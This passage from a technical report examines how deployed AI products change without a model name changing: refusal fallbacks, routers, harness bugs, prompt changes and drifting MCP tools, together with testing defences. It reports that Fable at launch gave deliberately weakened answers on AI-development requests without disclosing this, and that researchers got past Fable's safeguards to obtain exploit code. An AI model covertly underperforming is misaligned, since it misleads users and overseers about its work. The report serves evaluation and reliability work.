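A third approach is to separate the tasks by which model worked on them. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus took over some or all of the work. The gap doesn't measure the effect of rerouting, because the diverted tasks concerned different subjects and may have been harder. In the article, the combined pass rate is 22.0% and Fable refused about 35% of tasks. With that share, the formula above gives a combined rate of 21.0%, so the figures may not all refer to the same set of tasks.

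At launch, Fable also had a safeguard that testers could not have found by checking the model name in the response, because Fable itself still wrote the affected answers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised within about a day of the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible.

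### The stricter classifier of July 2026

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed export controls on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone on 12 June. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

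The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had already made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. It did not publish the new false-alarm rate.

The company Mercor tested Fable before and after the suspension on APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the share of tasks solved on a single attempt fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Fable still led the ranking, well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. The loss was very uneven:

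| Benchmark | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration (building and connecting systems) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability (debugging with data from running systems) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (professional services work) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The fall on APEX-SWE is probably larger than chance would produce. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a margin of error of ±6.2 points for the June score. If this is a 95% margin and July's was about the same, the margin for the difference between two independent runs is about 8.8 points, which is less than the 10.7-point fall.

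Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier. The results fit that explanation, because the score fell most on debugging, where Anthropic had warned of more false alarms, and hardly changed elsewhere. But Mercor does not report how many tasks went to Opus 4.8. It also ran its first test before the public launch, so the June score may not reflect the classifiers the public had that month.

The missing count matters because very different rates of rerouting could produce the same fall. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 26 points below Fable on the Observability tasks. If Opus completed diverted tasks at its usual rate, the classifier would have had to divert about 74% of all the tasks to lower the score by 19.3 points. If every flagged task failed, flagging 28% would have been enough. These estimates assume that the flagged tasks were about as hard as the rest.

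How a tester scores rerouted tasks can make a drop in performance look much steeper. Suppose a debugging benchmark has twelve equally weighted tasks, only three of them reach Fable, and the tester scores the other nine as zero. Fable could score no more than 25%, even if Opus 4.8 fixed the bug in all nine. This scoring is a reasonable way to measure how much of Fable's own work a user can get, but it doesn't show whether the user's bug was fixed. A headline saying that Fable had lost most of its debugging ability would be wrong about the model and possibly about the product.

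### Recording which model answered

Testers can avoid much of this confusion by recording which model produced each answer. Anthropic's API names the model that answered, inserts a marker where one model took over from another, and lists every attempt, including any that a classifier stopped. The marker is absent if a later message in the same conversation goes straight to the fallback model, because no model declined that message. Code that counts only markers will therefore undercount rerouted answers.

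Inspect, the UK government's evaluation tool, collects these details automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect stores the requested model, the model that answered and the number of requests that the fallback served. Inspect also adds up the fallbacks for each test task, including any in sub-agents or in the models that marked the answers. Testers can filter for tasks with at least one fallback and report those results separately.

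If the tester has not set up a fallback, Inspect normally scores a refused task, which usually gets zero. UK AISI warns that this zero looks the same as a genuine failure. The tester can instead have Inspect raise an error whenever a model refuses. This stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal unless the tester also sets a second option that lets the remaining tasks continue.

The fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the setting and displays a warning. The same test script could therefore measure Fable with Opus as its fallback on one platform and Fable alone on another.

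The retailer also has to decide who chooses the fallback model. If it leaves the choice to Anthropic, the fallback model depends on the kind of refusal, and Anthropic may change its recommendations. The retailer can instead name up to three permitted models that it has already tested, which gives it a more stable baseline. Under either arrangement, the API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, and a test at a quiet time would not reveal this.

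Small changes to a prompt or a tool can affect the route as well. One of Anthropic's classifiers declines requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and the company lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's input among the common triggers. If the retailer added such a field to its refund tool to check later why the agent paid each refund, the classifier might decline some refund requests. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so the retailer would have to reword the field.

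How the retailer displays answers also affects what the fallback does when a classifier interrupts one. If the retailer streams answers, so that text appears on the customer's screen as the model writes it, the fallback continues from the text already there. If the retailer waits for complete answers, the fallback starts over without seeing the interrupted text.

### GPT-5's automatic switcher

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users got several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower one reasoned about harder problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models handled further questions.

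GPT-5's router failed on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber". He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering (both quoted in Willison, 2025). A benchmark that called the reasoning model directly would have missed the fault, since nothing was wrong with that model.

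It is hard to say how much of the criticism of GPT-5 came from the broken switcher. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggests that years of extravagant promises had also set users up for disappointment. When OpenAI repaired the switcher, Altman announced that the company was also adjusting the rule for choosing between the models, so comparing answers from before and after the repair would mix the effects of both changes.

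This kind of router may also change without a new release. OpenAI trained its router continuously on signals from live use, such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. An outside tester who got a good result in August could not assume that the same question would go to the same model in September.

OpenAI later removed part of this routing deliberately. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes a release note dated 11 December 2025. Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and ChatGPT stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model. This could affect those users as much as a new model would, even though OpenAI changed only the rule for which users get which model.

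### Sentry's missing exception

Sentry sells software that helps developers find errors in their programs. Its AI agent, Seer, writes a short summary of each new error using a small Gemini model rented through Google's cloud. On 21 February 2026, 80–90% of requests for these summaries failed in Sentry's European service. In *Seer fixes Seer*, Dubey traced the outage to a fallback rule.

Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one European region of Google's cloud and used only about 12% of it. In several other regions, it relied on shared capacity, which was not guaranteed at busy times. If a region returned six errors within a short period, Seer temporarily stopped using it. This rule saved time, because a failed request took two to four seconds to come back and an interactive session could involve 50 to 100 requests.

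The rule needed an exception so that Seer would never abandon the reserved region. Sentry's American service had one. When the company later bought reserved capacity in Europe, its engineers forgot to add the same exception there. The omission did no visible harm for months, until Google had trouble serving the Gemini model in Europe:

1. The reserved region began to return occasional errors, although it still answered most requests.
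2. After six errors, Seer stopped using it and sent all traffic to the shared regions.
3. These regions did not have enough capacity and began to reject requests.
4. Seer blocked them too, one after another, until it had no European region left.

Sentry's rule had turned a partial fault at Google into an almost complete outage. The rule counted errors but not successful requests, so Seer treated six failures in 10,000 requests, which hardly matter, the same as six in ten, which suggest a serious problem. Sentry restored the service with a six-line correction and planned to replace the count with an error rate.

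A test of the American service would have passed, and so would any European test in which all of Google's regions worked. To find the fault, the engineers would have had to simulate six errors from the reserved region in the European configuration and check where the next request went. Such a test doesn't need a language model. For the retailer, each country with its own routing settings therefore has its own baseline, even if the models and prompts are the same everywhere.

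The outage was easy to notice because it produced about 42,000 errors. A rule that had sent the same traffic to a weaker model without causing errors might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, forgetful and inconsistent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

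| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes did not affect developers who called the same models through the API. Within Claude Code, they reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but erratic decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

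The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a user's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests indicated that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks, so the company lowered the default to medium.

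In this case, the tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much its users would mind. It told them about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed with the default. Anthropic eventually restored high effort as the default after users said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks.

**The deleted reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it edited a file or called a tool. Anthropic also caches processed conversations, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation, and the next request has to process it all again.

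Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume such sessions. If a user had been away for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every later turn. For example, if a programmer asked Claude to repair a payment module and returned after 70 minutes, each request from then on would include only the latest block of reasoning. If the programmer sent another message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn would disappear. Claude would keep editing files, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier decisions.

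Repeatedly deleting old reasoning made the model seem forgetful to users. It also meant that new requests no longer matched the stored conversation, so the cache could not be used. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage allowances running out too quickly.

Both people and software had reviewed the change's code several times without noticing the bug. Unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification missed it too, and so did Anthropic's own staff when they used the new version. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

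These tests missed the bug largely because it appeared only after an hour's pause, and even end-to-end tests usually cover a limited set of situations. A more suitable test would have moved the system's clock forward by an hour, sent several messages and counted the reasoning blocks in each outgoing request. It could have used a scripted stand-in for the model, provided the test ran with the affected users' display settings.

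Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't establish how often the newer model would find other bugs or raise false alarms.

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so before the model's release Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline.

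During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and measured the effect of each line in the prompt by removing lines one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. When many evaluations are run, one may show a small drop by chance. The similar result on two models makes that less likely here, although Anthropic did not publish a margin of error or say whether the drop was relative or in percentage points. Anthropic also said that the instruction lowered performance in combination with other prompt changes.

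Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to more gradually introduce changes that might reduce quality. It will also have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports objections that Anthropic's account did not resolve. One user thought it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. Others complained that Claude Code delegated more work than they expected to the cheaper Haiku model, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. In an automated process, people may not notice the weaker work until several steps later.

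InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Laurenzo could not identify the causes from outside, and Anthropic's account does not confirm all of the findings. But the audit shows that customers who keep logs can detect a change in behaviour even when the model's name stays the same.

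### Grok and the old instructions

On 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, later said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code that ran before a request reached the model. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's prompt.

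xAI then removed and tested individual instructions to find the ones responsible. It identified three. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In most discussions, an instruction to match the tone would probably do little harm. In a thread full of extremist posts, according to xAI, it led Grok to repeat and reinforce the hatred.

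xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at 3.13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. It said that no other service using its language models had been affected, which supports its claim that the fault lay outside the model.

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from xAI itself, and reports from the time complicate it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had added to the system prompt the weekend before. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July too, but its later statement does not mention it. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Grok also sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, which a tendency to imitate other people's posts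 does not fully explain. xAI and NPR both attributed the behavior to text that Grok received, but they identified different text.

xAI already had a procedure for testing Grok. It evaluates a new language model on its own, connects it to Grok's prompt and tools, and then tests the combination from end to end. Its statement does not say whether the update of 7 July went through these tests. If xAI ran them only for new models, they could not have caught a change to the surrounding code. After the incident, it deleted the old instructions and repeated its tests, this time including simulations of the threads that had provoked the offensive replies.

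A baseline containing only a hash of Grok's stored system prompt could also have missed this fault, because the extra instructions were added later, on the way to the model. The retailer should therefore hash the text that its harness finally sends, leaving out parts that vary between requests, such as the customer's message.

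## Changes to tools and connectors

An agent's results also depend on its tools, which other organisations often own. If the retailer rents its refund tool from a payment company, that company can change the tool at any time while the retailer's model, prompt and harness stay the same. The agent's call then arrives intact but no longer does the same thing. This differs from the problem with Kimi K2 on vLLM, where the inference engine lost tool calls before they reached the harness.

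### What the model sees of a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server lists the tools it offers. The harness requests this list and shows the model each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema, which specifies the arguments, their types and which are required.

The model does not see the tool's code, which determines what happens when an optional argument is missing, which account or database the tool acts on, and what the tool has permission to do. The owner's description of the tool may cover some of this, but it can be incomplete or out of date.

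An ordinary call also doesn't identify the version of the tool that the model read about (Kim and Kang, 2026, *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*). In a post by the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project (2026), an example call to search for "otters" includes the protocol version and the calling program's name and version, but not the search tool's version. The same post explains that MCP no longer has sessions, so any request can go to any copy of a server. If an operator is halfway through updating the copies, the model may read the new version's description before the old version carries out its call.

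An update can change the description, the schema, the behaviour or all of them together:

| What changes | Example in the refund tool | Would a comparison of definitions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Refunds an order" becomes "Refunds an order; look up the order first" | Yes |
| Schema | A new optional field specifies which account receives the money | Yes |
| Behaviour only | A call without an amount used to refund one item and now refunds the whole order | No |

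### A rollback that reverses the meaning of a call

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that lets agents create repositories, with an optional field called "private". In version 1.3 of the server, a call that omitted this field created a public repository. GitHub reversed the default in June 2026, and according to its documentation for version 1.4, a new repository is private unless the call specifies otherwise.

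The new default is safer, but it creates a risk if an operator later returns to version 1.3:

1. The harness gets its tool list from a server running version 1.4.
2. A user asks for a private repository named project-x. The model reads that private is the default and correctly returns only the name.
3. The harness holds the call until a person approves it.
4. Meanwhile, the operator finds an unrelated fault in version 1.4 and rolls the server back to 1.3.
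5. The person approves the call and the harness sends it. Version 1.3 accepts it as valid and creates a public repository.

Neither the model nor the person made a mistake, and the call did not change. If the model had included "private: true", both versions would have created a private repository.

Kim and Kang confirmed the difference by running both official releases with a recorder in place of GitHub's service, so they could read each request without creating anything. They also reproduced the fault in two ordinary deployments. In one, two old and two new servers shared the traffic at random, and every call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 requested a public repository. In the other, a standard rolling update replaced version 1.4 with 1.3 while calls were waiting to be released, and all of those calls requested public repositories.

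An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement may come too late for a call the model has already written. Kim and Kang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool whose default recipient changed while a call was waiting for permission. The server announced the change, but the software around the model kept the old arguments, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new default recipient.

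### A read-only mode that allowed changes

Someone who compared the two GitHub descriptions could have spotted the new default, but the same check would have missed a change in DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, because the tool's schema stayed the same. DBHub's read-only mode should prevent any change to the data. When Kim and Kang sent the same call to two versions in this mode, version 0.22.2 changed the database, while 0.22.6 rejected the call in all five runs.

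An operator who tested version 0.22.6 and later rolled back to 0.22.2 would therefore lose a protection without a visible sign. Kim and Kang found a similar difference in MCP's reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The older version wrongly treated part of a call as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers across 9,273 versions. By the latest version, the owners had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes in published packages were rewritten descriptions and added tools. The study also checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Developers can at least notice the error when a server stops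 working.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of MCP's public registry, a directory that harnesses use to find and install servers. In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% (about 21% of all listed servers) had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions.

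Kraishan counts 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes may only be edits to a description, but 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host while keeping their registered name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

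The census can't show how often the tools themselves changed, because the registry does not store tool definitions. An owner could rewrite every tool on a server without changing anything Kraishan measured.

Evidence about hidden changes in behaviour comes from a much smaller sample. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks, keeping each server at a fixed version. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with updated content. The responses of a fourth, which recommends Amazon's documentation, drifted until they no longer resembled the original ones. The last three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the installer had picked a newer version of a library they depended on. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice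 in any of these changes.

### How tool updates affect agents

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how such updates affect an agent. They selected 123 servers that need no access keys and had a model write tasks that require several tools. After a quality check, 201 tasks remained, such as finding morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and adding them to a travel plan. On average, an agent had about 26 tools available and needed four or five calls per task.

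Claude Opus 4.5 then simulated the servers' developers. In each round, it chose one of eleven kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and edited the server's code. It was told to preserve the original functions, and another model tested the edited tools, so the tasks should have remained solvable. Agents attempted each task with the original servers, and again after three and five rounds of changes. DeepSeek-Chat then scored how well each agent had fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

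| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The percentages describe a judge's score, so they don't mean that GPT-5.4 failed 13.7% more tasks. Its one-point loss is well beyond the variation between the five evaluations that Liu and colleagues averaged, while Opus's loss of 0.38 is only slightly larger than that variation. The three best models scored almost the same on the original servers, so a test on those servers alone would not have predicted which would handle the updates best.

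Adding a tool lowered the score most, by an average of 0.96 points. Adding a tool and adjusting the descriptions of related ones lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing unneeded parameters raised it slightly. These figures are approximate, because when a server had changed in several ways, Liu and colleagues divided the loss equally among the types of change.

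The train task shows how a harmless-looking edit can mislead an agent. The ticket tool originally accepted a city name, and the agent used it to find all trains between the two cities. After an update, the parameter's description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and then searched between only one station in each city, so it missed trains that used other stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

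All the calls in that example had a valid format. Across the benchmark, errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by 34–36%, while malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly. A test that checks only whether calls are valid would therefore miss most of the added errors. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of earlier workflows recovered about half of the performance it had lost.

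A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed more visibly in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026), which tested it with outdated examples in tool descriptions, renamed parameters and extra tools with similar descriptions. The extra tools again caused most of the failures. Across two benchmarks, the model failed 67 requests that it had handled correctly before the changes, and 65 of these failures involved an invalid or incomplete call. Software that detected such calls and asked the model to correct them recovered 52 of the 67 requests but used 33–47% more tokens. The software would not have helped with GitHub's rollback, where the call was valid.

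### Whether the simulated updates were realistic

Because a model had written the updates, Liu and colleagues checked whether they resembled real ones. They converted code changes into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and compared these by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Three embedding models gave these averages:

| Comparison | BGE-M3 | CodeT5 | StarCoder2 |
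|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated update with real update | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Real update with real update | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Updates from randomly paired servers | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The simulated updates were therefore about as similar to real ones as real ones were to each other, but similar code edits may still affect an agent differently.

A more direct check used 50 real older versions of the servers and 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones, which is 12.3% lower. With the older versions, Sonnet's score was 11.7% lower and Opus's was 4.1% lower. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that real updates cause the same problem. However, the older versions came first, so the scores were higher after the updates.

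Both results would make sense if the tasks suited the tool versions that the benchmark's creators wrote and screened them for. The experiments are good evidence that a score obtained with one version of a tool may not hold for another, but much weaker evidence that the next real update will lower an agent's score by 14%.

### What products do when an approved tool changes

Many products ask a person to approve a tool before an agent may use it. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined what happens to this approval when the tool's schema later allows more than before. Their test server offered a tool for reading files. In the middle of a session, it removed a restriction that had kept the tool inside a sandbox and added a field for a web address, but kept the name and description. The results are from 30 September 2026:

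| Product | Evidence | Response to the wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python development kits | Test | Send the newly allowed call without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test | Same by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code | Source code | Approval remains attached to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Loads the new definition; permission rules match the tool's name |
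| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Test | No warning, because it compared only descriptions |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Unclear |

None of the six products whose behaviour Ameur and colleagues could determine asked for approval again. The paper notes that browsers are stricter and disable an extension when an update gives it a new permission. If the retailer's staff had approved the refund tool in one of these six products, their approval would also have covered a later version that could send the money to any account.

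### Defences and their costs

Developers can guard against changed tools in several ways, each of which leaves gaps:

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the tool's version | New releases of software that the developer installs | Changes in hosted services, data and unpinned dependencies | Security fixes also have to wait |
| Hashing the definition | Any edit to the name, description or schema | Changed behaviour behind the same definition | A question to the user after every edit |
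| Asking only when the schema widens | New arguments and newly permitted values | Changed descriptions and behaviour | Fewer questions, but still many |
| Probing the tool's behaviour | Different responses to test calls | Changes that no test call reaches, and hidden side effects | Up to 512 calls per check |
| Binding a call to its implementation | A waiting call that would reach another version | Faults in the version for which the model wrote the call | Extra infrastructure and an analysis of each tool |

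Version pinning is the simplest of these, but the retailer can't pin a tool that runs on the payment company's servers. Pinning also preserves old faults. A developer who had pinned DBHub at 0.22.2 would have kept its defective read-only mode. The three tools whose error messages changed after a reinstallation show that the developer also needs to pin the software a tool depends on.

A product can also store a hash of the approved definition and ask the user again whenever the hash changes. Ameur and colleagues applied several such rules to 604 releases of 39 servers. Hashing the whole definition would have produced 2,004 requests to reapprove existing tools, 807 of them because only a description or title had changed. Hashing only the schema would have produced 1,197. Users who face this many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

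**Asking only when a schema widens.** Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that preserves approval when an update gives the agent no new options. It differs from the usual test of backward compatibility, which asks whether old calls still work:

backward compatible: C(old) ⊆ C(new)

approval carries over: V(new) ⊆ V(old)

Here C is the set of calls a schema accepts, and V is the set of combinations of argument values those calls can produce, including any defaults the schema declares. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second.

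Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer, illustrates the difference. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional field for the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But an agent could now choose the shell, and a user's rule about safe commands might not hold in a different shell. SchemaCaps suspends the tool until the user approves the new version.

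This rule produced 645 questions, about a third as many as hashing whole definitions. A rule based on backward compatibility produced 617, but it accepted 412 schema-widening updates without a question. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the compatible updates widened an argument that mattered for security, such as where data goes or how a command runs. Many of the other questions probably concerned harmless additions, such as a limit on the number of search results. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so it would miss a new default that the owner mentions only there.

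**Probing the tool's behaviour.** ProbeID works without comparing definitions. When a developer first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that change every time. Later, it repeats a secret random selection of these calls and calculates the average difference:

D = (1/m) × Σ d(yᵢ, rᵢ)

Here m is the number of test calls, yᵢ is the new response to call i, rᵢ is the stored one, and d ranges from 0 for identical responses to 1 for entirely different ones. If D exceeds a threshold, ProbeID refuses the tool.

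If a change affects a share s of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random calls reveals it is 1 − (1 − s)^m. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 59 calls give a 95% chance of revealing it. But ProbeID's threshold allows small average differences, and changes to 5% of inputs went undetected on 14 of 22 locally run tools. A test that rejects any difference needs fewer calls, but it only suits tools that always give the same response to the same request.

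Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID on 16 agent tasks after replacing some of the agent's tools with copies that returned wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored test calls didn't trigger the changed behavior. The benchmark rated every task a success in all conditions, even when the agent had received wrong values. An end-to-end test can therefore miss a faulty tool if it checks only whether the agent appears to finish.

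The retailer could safely probe its order lookup in this way, but probing the refund tool would pay out real money unless the payment company offers a test account. Replaying recorded tool results would avoid the payments, but those results come from the old version of the tool, so they can't reveal a change in the new one.

**Binding a call to its implementation.** Kim and Kang address the GitHub rollback with a method they call formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the harness stores the definition that the model read and a signed record of the exact software behind it. A gateway sends the call only to that software. If the operator has retired the software, the gateway may use one replacement, but only if the harness recorded it when the model wrote the call and an analysis found that the call would stay within its approved effects.

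Kim and Kang compared this method with simpler policies on six calls. The model had written the calls for GitHub's version 1.4, but the operator replaced that version with 1.3 while they were still waiting. Three of the calls included "private: true", and the other three omitted the field.

| Policy | Calls with "private: true" completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories requested |
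|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only version 1.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow version 1.3 for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The analysis requires a reviewed profile of each tool's code. Four profiles covered 29 of 32 official releases, and the other three needed human review. In a test across several machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to a single call, and under heavier load they reduced throughput to 62.7% of its level without them. The method protects only calls that the model has already written. If an operator rolls DBHub back to 0.22.2, the model's new calls will run on that version, with its faulty read-only mode.

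An easier precaution is to have the harness require a value for every argument that matters. In the GitHub example, "private: true" was enough. Explicit arguments don't protect against other changes, though. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, a prompt got the model to write safe explicit values, but nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one it had read about.

Developers can also use the release note to write a test for the documented change. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for code that models had repaired after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Of the wrong repairs, 41.0% passed tests with typical inputs, and adding one unusual input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5%. The benefit was smaller when GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote whole programs. Among its wrong programs that ran without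 errors on a typical input, the share that passed the tests fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

A test for GitHub's version 1.4 would create a repository without the "private" field and check who can see it. This approach depends on a release note, and the owner of a hosted tool may never publish one.

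## Deciding which changes need a test of the whole system

When the retailer learns that the payment company has changed its refund tool, it has to decide how much of its agent to retest. Testing too little may let a fault reach customers, but testing everything takes a lot of time and money and delays useful changes such as security fixes.

### Three approaches to retesting

The case for testing everything goes back to a principle that engineers at Google called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes it for models that combine many input signals. If the distribution of one input's values changes, the importance of all the other inputs may change too. The same applies to changes in settings, sampling methods and thresholds.

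Even an improvement to one part of a system can make the system perform worse. Sculley and colleagues give the example of an input signal that has always been slightly wrong. The model has adapted to the error, so correcting the signal can make its predictions worse. Anthropic's top-k bug surfaced in a similar way, after engineers had corrected a different fault.

Taken literally, the principle means that any change invalidates every earlier result. Sculley and colleagues suggested more limited steps, such as isolating models from one another and measuring performance separately for different groups of inputs. Full retesting is also never complete, since a product with only ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible configurations. Anthropic comes close to full retesting for one kind of change. It has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system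 prompt.

A second approach, change impact analysis, identifies the functions and earlier test results that a change could affect. Regulated industries such as aviation rely on it, and Alibaba's engineers use a version of it for their inference engine. Its advocates argue that a tester with a limited budget learns more from running a hundred new tests of the affected part than from repeating a hundred unrelated ones.

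However, the analysis covers only the dependencies that somebody knows about. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose the retailer's accountants have a script that copies the reason for each refund from the agent's emails. New wording in those emails could break the script, but the analysis would miss this because no diagram of the agent would include the script.

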